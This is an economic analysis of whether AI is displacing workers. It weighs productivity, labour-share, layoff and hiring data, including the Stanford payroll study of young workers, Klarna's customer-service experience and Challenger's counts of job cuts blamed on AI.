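Labour share is the percentage of output that businesses pay to workers as wages and benefits. In the second quarter of 2026 it fell to 52.9% in the US nonfarm business sector, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). We would expect labour share to fall if companies were replacing staff with software and keeping the savings.

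Suppose the 1,000-worker economy produces 100,000 units and pays each worker 53 of them, so the labour share is 53%. If AI replaces 50 workers and nothing else changes, the other 950 receive 50,350 units, and the labour share falls to about 50.4%. Each 1% of workers replaced therefore lowers the labour share by about half a percentage point.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI is replacing about 132,000 jobs a year, which would lower the labour share by about 0.04 points a year. Even ten times as much replacement would lower it by less than half a point a year, so AI is unlikely to explain much of the decline unless it is also holding down the pay of people who keep their jobs.

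The labour share has also trended down since about 2000, long before generative AI. It falls whenever the value of what people produce in an hour grows faster than their hourly pay, which can happen for many reasons. Companies can raise prices faster than wages, which is easier when inflation is high. Consumer prices in July 2026 were 3.7% higher than a year earlier. Industries that need a lot of capital and few workers, such as data centres, can also grow faster than the rest of the economy.

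AI could also replace workers without lowering the labour share. If the 950 remaining workers in the example negotiated a raise from 53 units each to about 55.8, they would receive the same 53,000 units that 1,000 people had shared before. The labour share would be unchanged, although 50 people had lost their jobs to AI.

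## Could AI replace workers without productivity rising?

Dean Baker, an economist at CEPR, describes automation and "job-killing AI" as forms of productivity growth because they let companies produce more with each hour of human labour. If he is right, replacing workers without raising productivity is close to a contradiction. That holds within a single company that maintains its output with fewer staff. But the company also has to pay for the AI, and the people it dismissed usually look for other work, so its productivity gain may be smaller or absent in the national figures.

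### AI that costs almost as much as the workers

Employers have a reason to replace staff whenever AI is even slightly cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that take over people's work without saving much. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu's example is Tesla's decision to fully automate its California car plant. The automation led to delays and malfunctions, and Elon Musk later admitted it was a mistake.

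To include the price of AI in the economy of 1,000 workers, suppose the 50 people it replaces earned 60 units each, or 3,000 in total. Their employers instead pay a foreign supplier 2,900 units for an AI service that does the same work, saving 100 units. The 50 people find other jobs, where they produce 60 units each.

The old employers still produce 100,000 units, and the new jobs add 3,000. Statisticians subtract the 2,900 spent on the AI service, because it is an import. That leaves output of 100,100, so output per worker rises by only 0.1%, although AI has replaced 5% of the workforce. The same replacement raised productivity by 3% in the earlier version of the example, which ignored the cost of AI.

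The gain returns if the 50 people stay out of work or if the AI comes from a domestic supplier:

| Case | Total output | Workers | Output per worker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imported AI, the 50 find jobs | 100,100 | 1,000 | 100.1 | +0.1% |
| Imported AI, the 50 stay jobless | 97,100 | 950 | 102.2 | +2.2% |
| Domestic AI, the 50 find jobs | 103,000 | 1,000 | 103.0 | +3.0% |

If the 50 people stay jobless, the country is poorer but its productivity is higher, because their new jobs would have produced only 60 units each, well below the average.

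If the AI supplier is domestic, the 2,900 units that employers pay it count toward the country's output. The 3% gain depends on the supplier needing hardly any staff. If it hired 29 people away from jobs where they each produced 100 units, the country would lose 2,900 units of other output, and the gain would fall back to 0.1%.

The United States is closest to the domestic case, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are American and data centres need few staff. Countries that import most of their AI are closer to the 0.1% case. So-so automation could therefore hide more job replacement in the eurozone. Productivity has not accelerated there, which is otherwise the best evidence for Oxford Economics' argument.

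*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) offers some support for Baker's view. In its model, more AI raises output per worker whether AI helps people or substitutes for them, although wages rise only if it helps them. But the model treats AI as capital, so more of it always adds output. In the example, AI also keeps production going with fewer people, but the payment to a foreign supplier takes the gain away.

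A better reply is that the productivity gain stays small only if AI stays expensive. If the imported service cost 1,000 units instead of 2,900, productivity would rise by 2%. To keep the gain to 0.5% or less, the service would have to cost at least 2,500, or 83% of the wages it saves. According to Rogelberg, Slok has argued that "fierce competition" between AI companies is driving prices down. So-so automation could hide large-scale replacement for a while, but AI prices are unlikely to stay just below wages across many occupations for years.

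### Displaced workers in low-productivity jobs

In March 2017, Ryan Avent, who had recently published *The Wealth of Humans*, replied to economists who were using the productivity test against fears about robots. He quoted Duncan Weldon, who had written that a real robot revolution would bring "surging capital expenditure and soaring productivity". Avent answered that most people who lose their jobs to a machine can't afford to stop working.

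He asked readers to imagine a robot that could do the work of 30% of the workforce. Employment wouldn't fall by 30%, because most of the displaced people would compete for other jobs. Wages would fall until some people gave up on work and the rest were cheap enough to hire for jobs that produce very little. His example of such a job was the "fifth landscape worker" on the household staff of a technology magnate.

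In the 1,000-worker economy, the robot would replace 300 people. If they all stayed jobless, output per worker would rise by 43%, from 100 to 142.9 units. If they all found jobs producing 10 units each, total output would be 103,000 units and output per worker would rise by only 3%. Over ten years, that is about 0.3 percentage points a year, far too little to detect with confidence.

Low-productivity jobs alone can't cancel the whole gain, because even a job that produces little adds something to output. Avent also argued that cheap labour gives companies less reason to invest in labour-saving technology, so productivity grows more slowly in industries that machines haven't yet changed. This could account for the rest. He pointed to the Industrial Revolution, when British employers had more reason to invest in machines than their competitors on the continent because labour in Britain was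 expensive and energy was cheap.

But so much replacement could go unnoticed in the productivity figures only if wages collapsed, since no employer would pay someone 60 units to produce 10. If the new jobs produced 50 units each, productivity would rise by 15%, which would be hard to miss even over a decade. Avent's argument can explain very large replacement without a visible productivity gain only where many people are moving into very badly paid work, which we can look for in wage and employment data.

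*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) provides evidence for a milder version. Some jobs pay more than the same person could earn elsewhere, for instance because of union bargaining or licensing rules. Economists call the extra pay a rent. Employers can save the most by automating these jobs, even when the workers have no equally productive work to move to.

They estimate that automation pushed American workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than the workers could earn elsewhere. At that rate, someone earning 60 units could earn only about 44 in another job. Suppose the 50 people in the example move to jobs producing 44 units each, and the imported AI still costs 2,900. Their employers still save 100 units, but total output falls to 99,300 and productivity drops by 0.7%.

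Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised US total factor productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016. The loss of well-paid jobs offset 60% to 90% of that gain, leaving a net gain of 0.3% to 1.3% over the whole period, or less than 0.04 percentage points a year. They also attribute 52% of the increase in wage inequality between groups of workers to automation. If they are right, automation greatly changed the distribution of wages but barely raised total factor productivity.

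Their estimates depend on a model and on indirect signs of which jobs paid rents, such as low quit rates and the pay people lost after a layoff. Output per hour probably rose more than total factor productivity did, because companies also bought equipment. Even without the offset, cost savings of 3% over 36 years come to less than 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to notice in annual figures. Their results are better evidence that slow automation can go undetected in productivity data than that rapid mass replacement could.

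Avent was writing about economies with strong job growth and weak productivity growth. The United States has recently had the opposite, with output growing much faster than hours worked. The eurozone fits Avent's description better, because hours are still growing and productivity growth is low, but we would see the same figures if AI had changed very little there.

### Slow benefits and hidden benefits

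In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US productivity had grown by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973, according to Rogelberg, and had slowed sharply since then, despite the spread of computers. Economists call this the Solow paradox. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, so people who expect a similar delay with AI often cite the paradox.

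The benefits of computers could have seemed late for two reasons, which have opposite implications for the productivity test. The benefits may have come slowly because companies needed time to learn how to use computers well, or statisticians may have missed some of them because they weren't counting everything that companies produced.

A delay in AI's productivity gains is consistent with Oxford Economics' view. Electricity took a generation to transform manufacturing because factories needed new layouts to take advantage of it. If companies are at a similar stage with AI, productivity is flat because AI isn't yet doing much of people's work. In that case, Oxford Economics is right to infer from flat productivity that AI isn't replacing many workers now, but the same data can't be used to predict what will happen once companies reorganise.

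Productivity would be a less reliable test if official figures miss part of what the economy produces, because AI could then already be replacing people without measured productivity rising. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains how this could happen. Companies that adopt a major new technology have to redesign how they work, train staff and develop management experience. These investments are valuable, but they are hard to see on a balance sheet, and national accounts often leave them out.

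Suppose AI takes over the work of 50 people in the 1,000-worker economy, and their employers dismiss them. Another 50 people stop their usual work and spend the year redesigning procedures and training colleagues. Recorded output falls to 95,000 because statisticians don't count what this second group produces. That is 100 for each of the 950 remaining workers, so measured productivity hasn't changed.

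If the reorganisation is finished the next year, the second group returns to its usual work. Output goes back to 100,000 and productivity rises by 5.3%, one year after the replacement that caused it. The improved procedures may then raise output further. Official figures will then overstate productivity growth, because they count the extra output but not the earlier investment that made it possible. The error dips and then rises over time, which gives the J-curve its name.

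The J-curve can hide continuing replacement only if unrecorded investment keeps growing. If AI replaced another 50 people each year, reorganisation would have to occupy 100 people in the second year and 150 in the third to keep measured productivity flat. If it occupied only 50 people each year, measured productivity would rise by 5.6% in the second year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted official figures to include unrecorded investment related to computers, software, and research and development. Adjusted total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. It therefore grew about 4% more than the official measure over those 13 years, or about 0.3 percentage points a year. An error of that size could hide about 500,000 replaced jobs a year in today's economy. The researchers found that the effect of AI itself was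 still "small but growing".

They inferred the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets are worth, the model counts part of the difference as assets that accountants haven't recorded. This works if investors value companies roughly correctly. In a stock market bubble, it would count excess optimism as hidden investment, so it is risky to apply to AI companies in 2026.

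The error could be larger now, because companies are investing much more. US spending on AI hardware has risen since 2022 by an amount equal to 2.1% of GDP. If companies had increased unrecorded spending on training and reorganisation by the same amount, recorded output would be about 2% too low. Spread over four years, this would hide about half a percentage point of growth a year, or around 800,000 replaced jobs. Nobody knows whether unrecorded spending has grown that much, but even if it has, the error would be far too small to hide the 3.1 percentage points of extra growth needed for AI to push unemployment to 10% in two years.

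*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026) similarly suggests that current figures on AI may understate progress because early investment is intangible and hard to measure. It also says that delegating routine tasks to AI often brings the first real jump in productivity that managers see. If so, measured productivity should begin to rise at about the time AI takes over whole tasks.

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that the United States was moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase", as Jason Ma reported for Fortune. If he is right, official US figures already overstate productivity growth or soon will. His view therefore gives little support to the idea that large-scale replacement is hidden in the US figures for 2026.

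The J-curve is also hard to refute because it predicts weak growth followed by strong growth, but not when the change will happen. Flat productivity could mean that companies are making investments that the statistics miss, or that AI has brought few benefits. Fortune (2026) reported that Graham, one of the researchers behind a survey of chief financial officers, thought the productivity gains the officers perceived were more of a wish than a fact.

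### Jobs cut to pay for AI

The *Challenger Report* (2026), from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, counted 83,387 US job cuts announced in April. Employers blamed AI for 21,490 of them, or 26%. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles". CBS News (2026) reported that some technology companies had told investors or staff they were shifting spending from labour to AI.

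These cuts don't count as replacement under the productivity test, because AI isn't doing the work. If employers in the 1,000-worker economy dismiss 50 people to pay for AI equipment that isn't ready to use, and nobody takes over their work, output and hours fall by the same proportion, so productivity doesn't change.

Productivity could still rise. If the remaining 950 people do all the work in the same hours, output per hour rises by 5.3% without any help from AI. If they work unpaid overtime to do it, output per hour rises less or not at all, because BLS tries to count those extra hours. Productivity can also rise for a time if the company dismisses people who were developing future products, since their absence doesn't immediately reduce sales.

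The test is right to leave these cuts out when the question is whether AI can already do people's jobs. But they weaken it as a test of whether people are losing their jobs because of AI, since it would miss them however many there were. Oxford Economics used budget cuts as an alternative explanation for the link between AI use and unemployment, but the people affected still lost their jobs.

In *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, Mark Ma (2026), a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, found signs of such cuts among US public companies. He and his colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs over five years. AI investments and layoffs tended to rise together, and some companies began laying off staff before they invested, to free up money for AI.

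They also analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Employees' comments about AI became much more negative after their companies announced AI layoffs, and companies whose staff viewed AI more favourably tended to be more productive. Mark Ma concludes that layoffs undermine the gains companies hope for. This is plausible because people who fear for their jobs may be less willing to help automate them. But the link with productivity could also arise because staff at struggling companies are unhappier about everything, including AI.

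### Jobs cut in expectation of AI

Other companies reduce staff because they expect AI to do the work soon. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) argue in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential* that this is common. They surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. According to HRTech Cube's *Study*, only 2% said their organisations had made large cuts because of AI they were already using, while nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring because they expected future gains.

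Davenport and Srinivasan also found that 60% of organisations had cut staff, or planned to, in anticipation of AI. HRD's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes them as describing this as thirty times the number that had done so because of AI already in use. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the 60% includes cuts that were only planned, while the 2% figure for AI already in use counts only large cuts.

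These figures look high compared with other surveys. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026), 32% of the people surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. In the four-country survey of executives, about nine in ten companies reported no effect on employment. Executives may answer differently when asked about cuts "in anticipation of" AI, but it is hard to believe that most large employers have cut jobs for any AI-related reason.

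The productivity gain comes later if employers cut jobs in expectation of AI. If they dismiss 50 people one year before AI can do their work, output falls from 100,000 to 95,000 and productivity doesn't change. When the AI is ready, output returns to 100,000 and productivity rises by 5.3%. If the AI never works well enough, employers have to rehire people or accept the lower output.

Many employers that cut jobs seem to rehire. HRD cites research by the company Careerminds in which nearly a third of employers had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue and found no link between job cuts and financial returns. About 80% had reduced their workforces, according to Angelo (2026). Harvard Business Review's *AI Transformation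 Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles* adds that they did so while introducing what Gartner calls "autonomous business capabilities", so the 80% doesn't describe companies in general.

If the cuts had come from AI doing the same work more cheaply, we would expect the companies that made them to earn better returns. The lack of better returns fits budget cuts and premature layoffs better than successful replacement. Even a large wave of premature layoffs could go undetected in the productivity figures for only a year or two, because by then AI would be doing the work or employers would be rehiring.

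### Klarna and the quality of service

Klarna became the best-known case of a company that changed its mind about replacing people. In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that an assistant powered by OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, which it compared to the work of 700 full-time agents. The company also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

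Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year, or about $57,000 for each agent whose work it did. If that forecast was accurate, the saving was large compared with the likely cost of an agent, so this was not so-so automation.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that this had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always speak to a person.

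MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says the Oxford Economics briefing cites Klarna's plan to partly reverse 700 job cuts, but this oversimplifies both the cuts and the reversal. Klarna used the figure of 700 to describe how much work its AI assistant did. Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* describes the people the assistant replaced as contractors, not Klarna employees.

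The new recruitment also started with only two freelance agents. Siemiatkowski hoped that this flexible workforce would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" working for Klarna's outside suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. That would mostly exchange one group of human agents for another. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was still not replacing most employees who left and remained "very much still AI-first".

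By early 2026, Klarna was saying that its AI assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. Klarna's experience is therefore weak evidence that AI failed to replace people. It suggests that the company relied on AI more than some customers wanted, while AI continued to do most of the work.

A decline in service quality that isn't measured makes productivity look too high, so it can't explain why productivity looks flat. Klarna doesn't sell customer service separately, so an unhelpful answer doesn't lower its recorded output unless the customer buys less or leaves. If the company pays for fewer hours of work and its sales hold up, its measured productivity rises even though customers are getting worse service.

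In the 1,000-worker economy, AI that does the work of 50 people badly still raises measured productivity by 5.3% if statisticians don't notice the drop in quality. If customers notice and buy less, the gain shrinks, but it disappears only if they buy 5,000 fewer units, which would mean the AI's work was worth nothing. Companies would be unlikely to keep such a system for long.

Unrecorded improvements have the opposite effect. If Klarna's customers did save nine minutes each time, the time saved wouldn't count as output, so official figures would understate what the assistant achieved. They would still include any fall in agents' working hours.

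### Falling demand

People who lose their jobs spend less, so replacing workers with AI could reduce total sales. If output fell as fast as hours worked, productivity wouldn't rise. But this would require the fall in demand to reduce output without leading employers to cut more jobs.

Suppose a workforce of 1,000 loses 50 workers to AI, who then stay out of work, and total demand falls from 100,000 units to 95,000. If the remaining 950 workers keep their jobs, output per worker is still 100 units, although they could produce more. If employers cut another 50 jobs to match the lower demand, output per worker rises to 95,000 divided by 900, or 105.6.

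Falling demand can therefore hide replacement only while employers hoard labour. They might do so for several quarters in a recession, but companies that have just replaced staff to save money seem unlikely to keep many others with nothing to do. This explanation also doesn't fit the United States in 2026, where output has been growing.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models competing companies that automate more than is efficient. If AI is only as productive as the workers it replaces, companies automate purely to cut costs, and they produce the same amount with fewer people. If AI is more productive, each company also hopes to take customers from its rivals, so they all automate even more. No company gains market share in the end, but total output rises. In this model, output per worker can rise even when companies automate too much.

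### Free AI at home

AI can also replace workers when their customers replace a paid service with a chatbot. Suppose 50 travel agents each sell 100 units of advice a year, and their customers switch to a free chatbot. Recorded output falls by 5,000 units and the workforce by 50, so output per worker stays at 100. If the customers spend the money they save on other things, and the travel agents find equally productive work providing those things, output returns to 100,000 with 1,000 workers. Measured productivity still hasn't changed, although AI has taken over the work of 50 people and households get the advice for free.

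Unlike a fall in demand, this could hide replacement permanently, and it wouldn't require anyone to lose pay or stay out of work. Using browsing data from 200,000 US households, researchers at Stanford found that generative AI made online tasks such as travel planning, shopping and job hunting 76% to 176% more efficient. People mostly used the time saved for leisure, according to Rogelberg. But many of them would have planned their own trips without AI, in which case no paid worker lost any business.

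The effect is limited to services that people buy for themselves and can get from a chatbot, such as basic translation, tutoring or advice. When a business uses free AI instead of paying a translator, it produces the same output with fewer purchased services, so the gain does appear in national productivity.

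## Do layoffs and hiring point the same way?

Layoff and hiring data mostly support Oxford Economics' view that AI isn't replacing workers across the economy. The main exception is young people in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Their employment has fallen steadily behind that of other young workers, mainly because companies are hiring fewer of them.

### How Challenger counts layoffs

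The briefing's layoff figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies the job cuts US employers announce each month by the reason they give. It began counting AI as a separate reason in 2023. In the first eleven months of 2025, employers attributed nearly 55,000 cuts to AI and 245,000 to market and economic conditions, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Oxford Economics compared these numbers with the 1.5 million to 1.8 million Americans who lose a job in a typical month.

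That comparison may understate AI's role. The AI cuts averaged about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of all job losses. But Challenger counts only announced cuts, which averaged about 106,000 a month in 2025, and most employers don't announce layoffs. If AI had caused the same share of unannounced losses as of announced ones, the total would have been about 75,000 jobs a month. The true number was probably much lower, because companies that announce layoffs tend to be large, and large companies use AI more.

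The count can also be too high, because it relies on what employers say. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, told Lichtenberg that companies often blame AI in the headline and then say only that they expect AI to cover the work. He also described research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced to please the stock market and never carried out. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast recommend that employers name the work that AI changes, which would make their announcements more convincing.

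If companies blame AI for job cuts to impress investors, it often doesn't work. A Financial Times analysis, carried by The Irish Times, found that fewer than half of the job-cut announcements it studied lifted the company's share price the next day. Shares in companies that cited AI then did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq over 30 trading days. The companies may still have hoped for a better reception, and the weak performance may partly reflect the fact that struggling companies are more likely to cut jobs.

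Challenger's count leaves out recruitment freezes and unfilled posts, as Lichtenberg points out, and this is its biggest gap. If AI mainly affects people who haven't been hired yet, the count will miss most of the effect.

### AI-attributed cuts in 2026

Employers blamed AI for far more cuts in 2026 than in 2025, but the number varied widely from month to month. The March figures come from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* and the November figures from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on Challenger's release.

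| Month in 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| March | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |

AI was the most common reason for layoffs from March to July. The pace then slowed, with the total for the year rising by only about 8,000 in two months, from about 112,000 by July to 120,136 by September.

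Andy Challenger said AI "was back in a big way" in November, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). He said consumer products makers and insurers were now citing it as a reason for job cuts, as well as technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, while technology companies announced 44% fewer than a year earlier.

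Procter & Gamble may account for much of the November rebound. It said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation, so many of the jobs it plans to cut will exist for years. Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 16,807 cuts announced by consumer products companies in November. It also counted 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, more than in any other state.

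Over eleven months, the change from 2025 is clear:

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Blamed on AI | about 55,000 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 21% |
| Blamed on market and economic conditions | 245,000 | about 155,000 |

The briefing put AI's share of 2025 layoffs at 4.5%, slightly below the 4.7% that Challenger's totals give. Part of the later increase in this share comes from a 92% fall in government layoffs, from roughly 300,000. Excluding government layoffs, AI's share still rose from about 6% to 21%.

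In January, Oxford Economics said that employers cited traditional reasons for job cuts "far more commonly" than AI. That is no longer true of the largest traditional reason, market and economic conditions, which employers blamed for only slightly more cuts than AI in 2026. Employers may have become keener to mention AI, but the briefing's comparison is now much weaker evidence against AI job replacement.

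### Few layoffs and little hiring

A wave of AI layoffs would push up claims for unemployment benefits. Instead, new claims averaged 195,000 a week over the four weeks to 7 November 2026, which Goldman Sachs called the lowest in the history of the series, according to Lichtenberg. Layoffs in September came to 1% of payrolls. These figures are better evidence against mass AI layoffs than Challenger's count is, because they include layoffs that employers never announced.

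The figures don't rule out replacement through weaker hiring. Employers made 5.4 million hires in September, equal to 3.4% of payrolls. If AI had led them to make 54,000 fewer hires, the hiring rate would have been about 0.03 percentage points lower, a change too small to show after rounding. Yet 54,000 jobs a month is almost five times Goldman's estimate of AI's net effect.

Lisa Simon, chief economist at the workforce data company Revelio Labs, told the Financial Times that AI was enabling much of the decline in hiring because people could do "a little bit more with less", but that she didn't find the big layoff announcements very credible. However, another paper cited in the same article found that the companies using AI most intensively hired 10% more workers than before they adopted it.

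Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimates for September and October by a combined 78,000. These figures confirm that hiring is weak, but a fall of 6,000 is tiny in an economy with more than 158 million jobs, and we can learn little about AI from a single month.

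AI is also creating some jobs. Goldman estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 above its usual trend since 2022. These jobs don't help a copywriter who can't find work, but they reduce the effect of any losses on total employment.

### The briefing's case on graduates

Unemployment among recent US graduates rose from about 3.9% in November 2022 to 5.5% in March 2025, then fell to about 4.9% by August. Oxford Economics blamed the rise partly on a weak labour market.

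Its other explanation was a larger supply of graduates. In the United States, the share of 22-to-27-year-olds with a university education rose from 32% in 2019 to 35%, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A three-point increase over several years is gradual, so it probably explains only part of the rise in unemployment. Lichtenberg, however, wrote in January that the share had reached 35% by 2019. If so, the increase came too early to explain the rise.

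The unemployment rate is also a crude measure of job replacement. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and ends up managing a shop counts as employed, so graduate unemployment can fall even as the jobs that graduates trained for become harder to get. We need data on particular occupations to see whether that is happening.

### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the briefing's view of young workers. It uses records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. Its main sample follows the same companies every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees.

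The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could automate their tasks, and divided them into five groups. They then compared employment across the groups for workers of different ages.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. If both categories started at 100, they ended at 89 and 110, so the researchers describe employment in the exposed occupations as 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

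Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses.

The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Workers in those jobs didn't leave or lose them more often. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Challenger's count and jobless claims would both miss nearly all of this drop in hiring.

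The researchers also used data from Anthropic on how people use its Claude models. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, but didn't show the same decline where people mostly used it to help with their own work. This is what we would expect if AI were replacing junior staff. The researchers suggest that AI is better at knowledge people can learn from textbooks than at knowledge they gain through experience, which would explain why older workers have fared better.

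Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, the 34th month of contraction in a row. ADP Research reported a yearly fall of 4.3% in June, so the decline may have eased slightly.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Critics have suggested other causes. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, and others pointed to over-hiring by technology companies or remote work, according to Fortune (2026). Torsten Slok of Apollo argued that young people always struggle when companies are neither hiring nor firing much.

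The Stanford researchers tested some of these explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology companies and computer occupations. They also compared the change in young workers' employment between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusting for one possible cause at a time. The table gives the results in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Researchers usually consider an estimate clearly different from zero if it is at least about twice its standard error.

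| Adjusted for | Companies tracked since 2018 | Companies tracked since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 (4.1) | −17.4 (3.8) |
| Remote work | −15.2 (4.6) | −18.5 (4.7) |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| All three | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap. Education explains at least half of it, and the rest could be due to chance.

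The education result may mean that demand for graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the unadjusted gap greatly exaggerates AI's effect. Or it may mean that AI is replacing the kind of work graduates do, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second reading but doesn't settle the matter. This finding also counts against Slok's explanation, because people can enter those jobs before they turn 22 and so depend less on being hired during a slump.

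The timing is also somewhat ambiguous, because employment in more and less exposed occupations was already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. By November 2022, however, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position, so the decline since then isn't just a correction of that divergence. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

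A more technical weakness is how the study accounts for conditions inside companies. Earlier versions led with estimates that adjusted for each company's overall hiring, so that one struggling employer couldn't create a gap by itself. The new version leads with the unadjusted 19%. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the adjusted estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up.

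The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. The sample has too many large companies and too few restaurants and shops to represent the whole economy. Government administrative data show a similar pattern by age and industry, so the gap is unlikely to exist only among ADP's clients.

The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. AI probably caused some of it, since the losses are largest for young workers in automated occupations, but the education result makes it risky to attribute the full 19% to AI.

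### Why the Yale Budget Lab found stability

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found little disruption across the whole economy. The mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release, but not fast enough to suggest a major shift, and people from AI-exposed jobs weren't staying unemployed for longer, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it*.

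Martha Gimbel, the lab's executive director, expects these two measures to change dramatically if AI does transform the job market. A later Yale analysis, described by the Financial Times, found that layoffs in the information sector had risen since December 2025 but couldn't link them directly to AI. Wages, hiring and job growth differed little between exposed occupations and others.

Yale's results are compatible with Stanford's, because the group that Stanford found falling behind is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022, which is under 6% of the whole sample. If their employment had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, total employment would have been higher by at most 1.2% of its 2022 level. Spread over more than three and a half years, that is about a third of a percentage point a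 year, too little to stand out in productivity figures. Some of them also found other work, which makes the overall effect even smaller.

The length of unemployment is a particularly poor measure of lost entry-level jobs, because researchers need to know what job unemployed people had before to classify their exposure to AI. A graduate whom nobody has hired yet has no previous job.

### Goldman's evidence from industries

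Goldman Sachs has become more confident that AI is affecting employment. Its December 2026 analysis found that AI was holding back jobs in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology. Outside manufacturing, industries that used AI more had weaker payroll growth, and higher AI use went with higher unemployment. Goldman called the relationship statistically significant.

Young technology workers now have a higher unemployment rate than technology workers in general. Goldman economist Sarah Dong wrote that AI's impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months", as quoted in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). In August, Goldman had described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". In a late October memo, it reported signs of them in finance, telecoms and administrative services.

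These findings have the same weakness as the St Louis Fed research that Oxford Economics questioned in January. Industries that use AI heavily may be losing jobs for other reasons, or cutting staff to pay for AI. But marketing, design and customer service are where we would expect language models to replace people first. The Stanford researchers also found a similar pattern in different data, so the two sets of findings make a stronger case together than either does alone.

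### Could the losses be waiting for a recession?

Low layoffs in 2026 may reflect the state of the economy more than AI's ability to replace workers. Goldman's Joseph Briggs studied how earlier technologies replaced workers and found that most of the job losses came in recessions. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the main evidence, the share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerk, secretary and machine operator. The share stayed stable while the economy was growing, then dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't return to its earlier level. Jobs lost only because of weak demand should have come back, so the lasting drops suggest that companies had found ways to manage without those workers.

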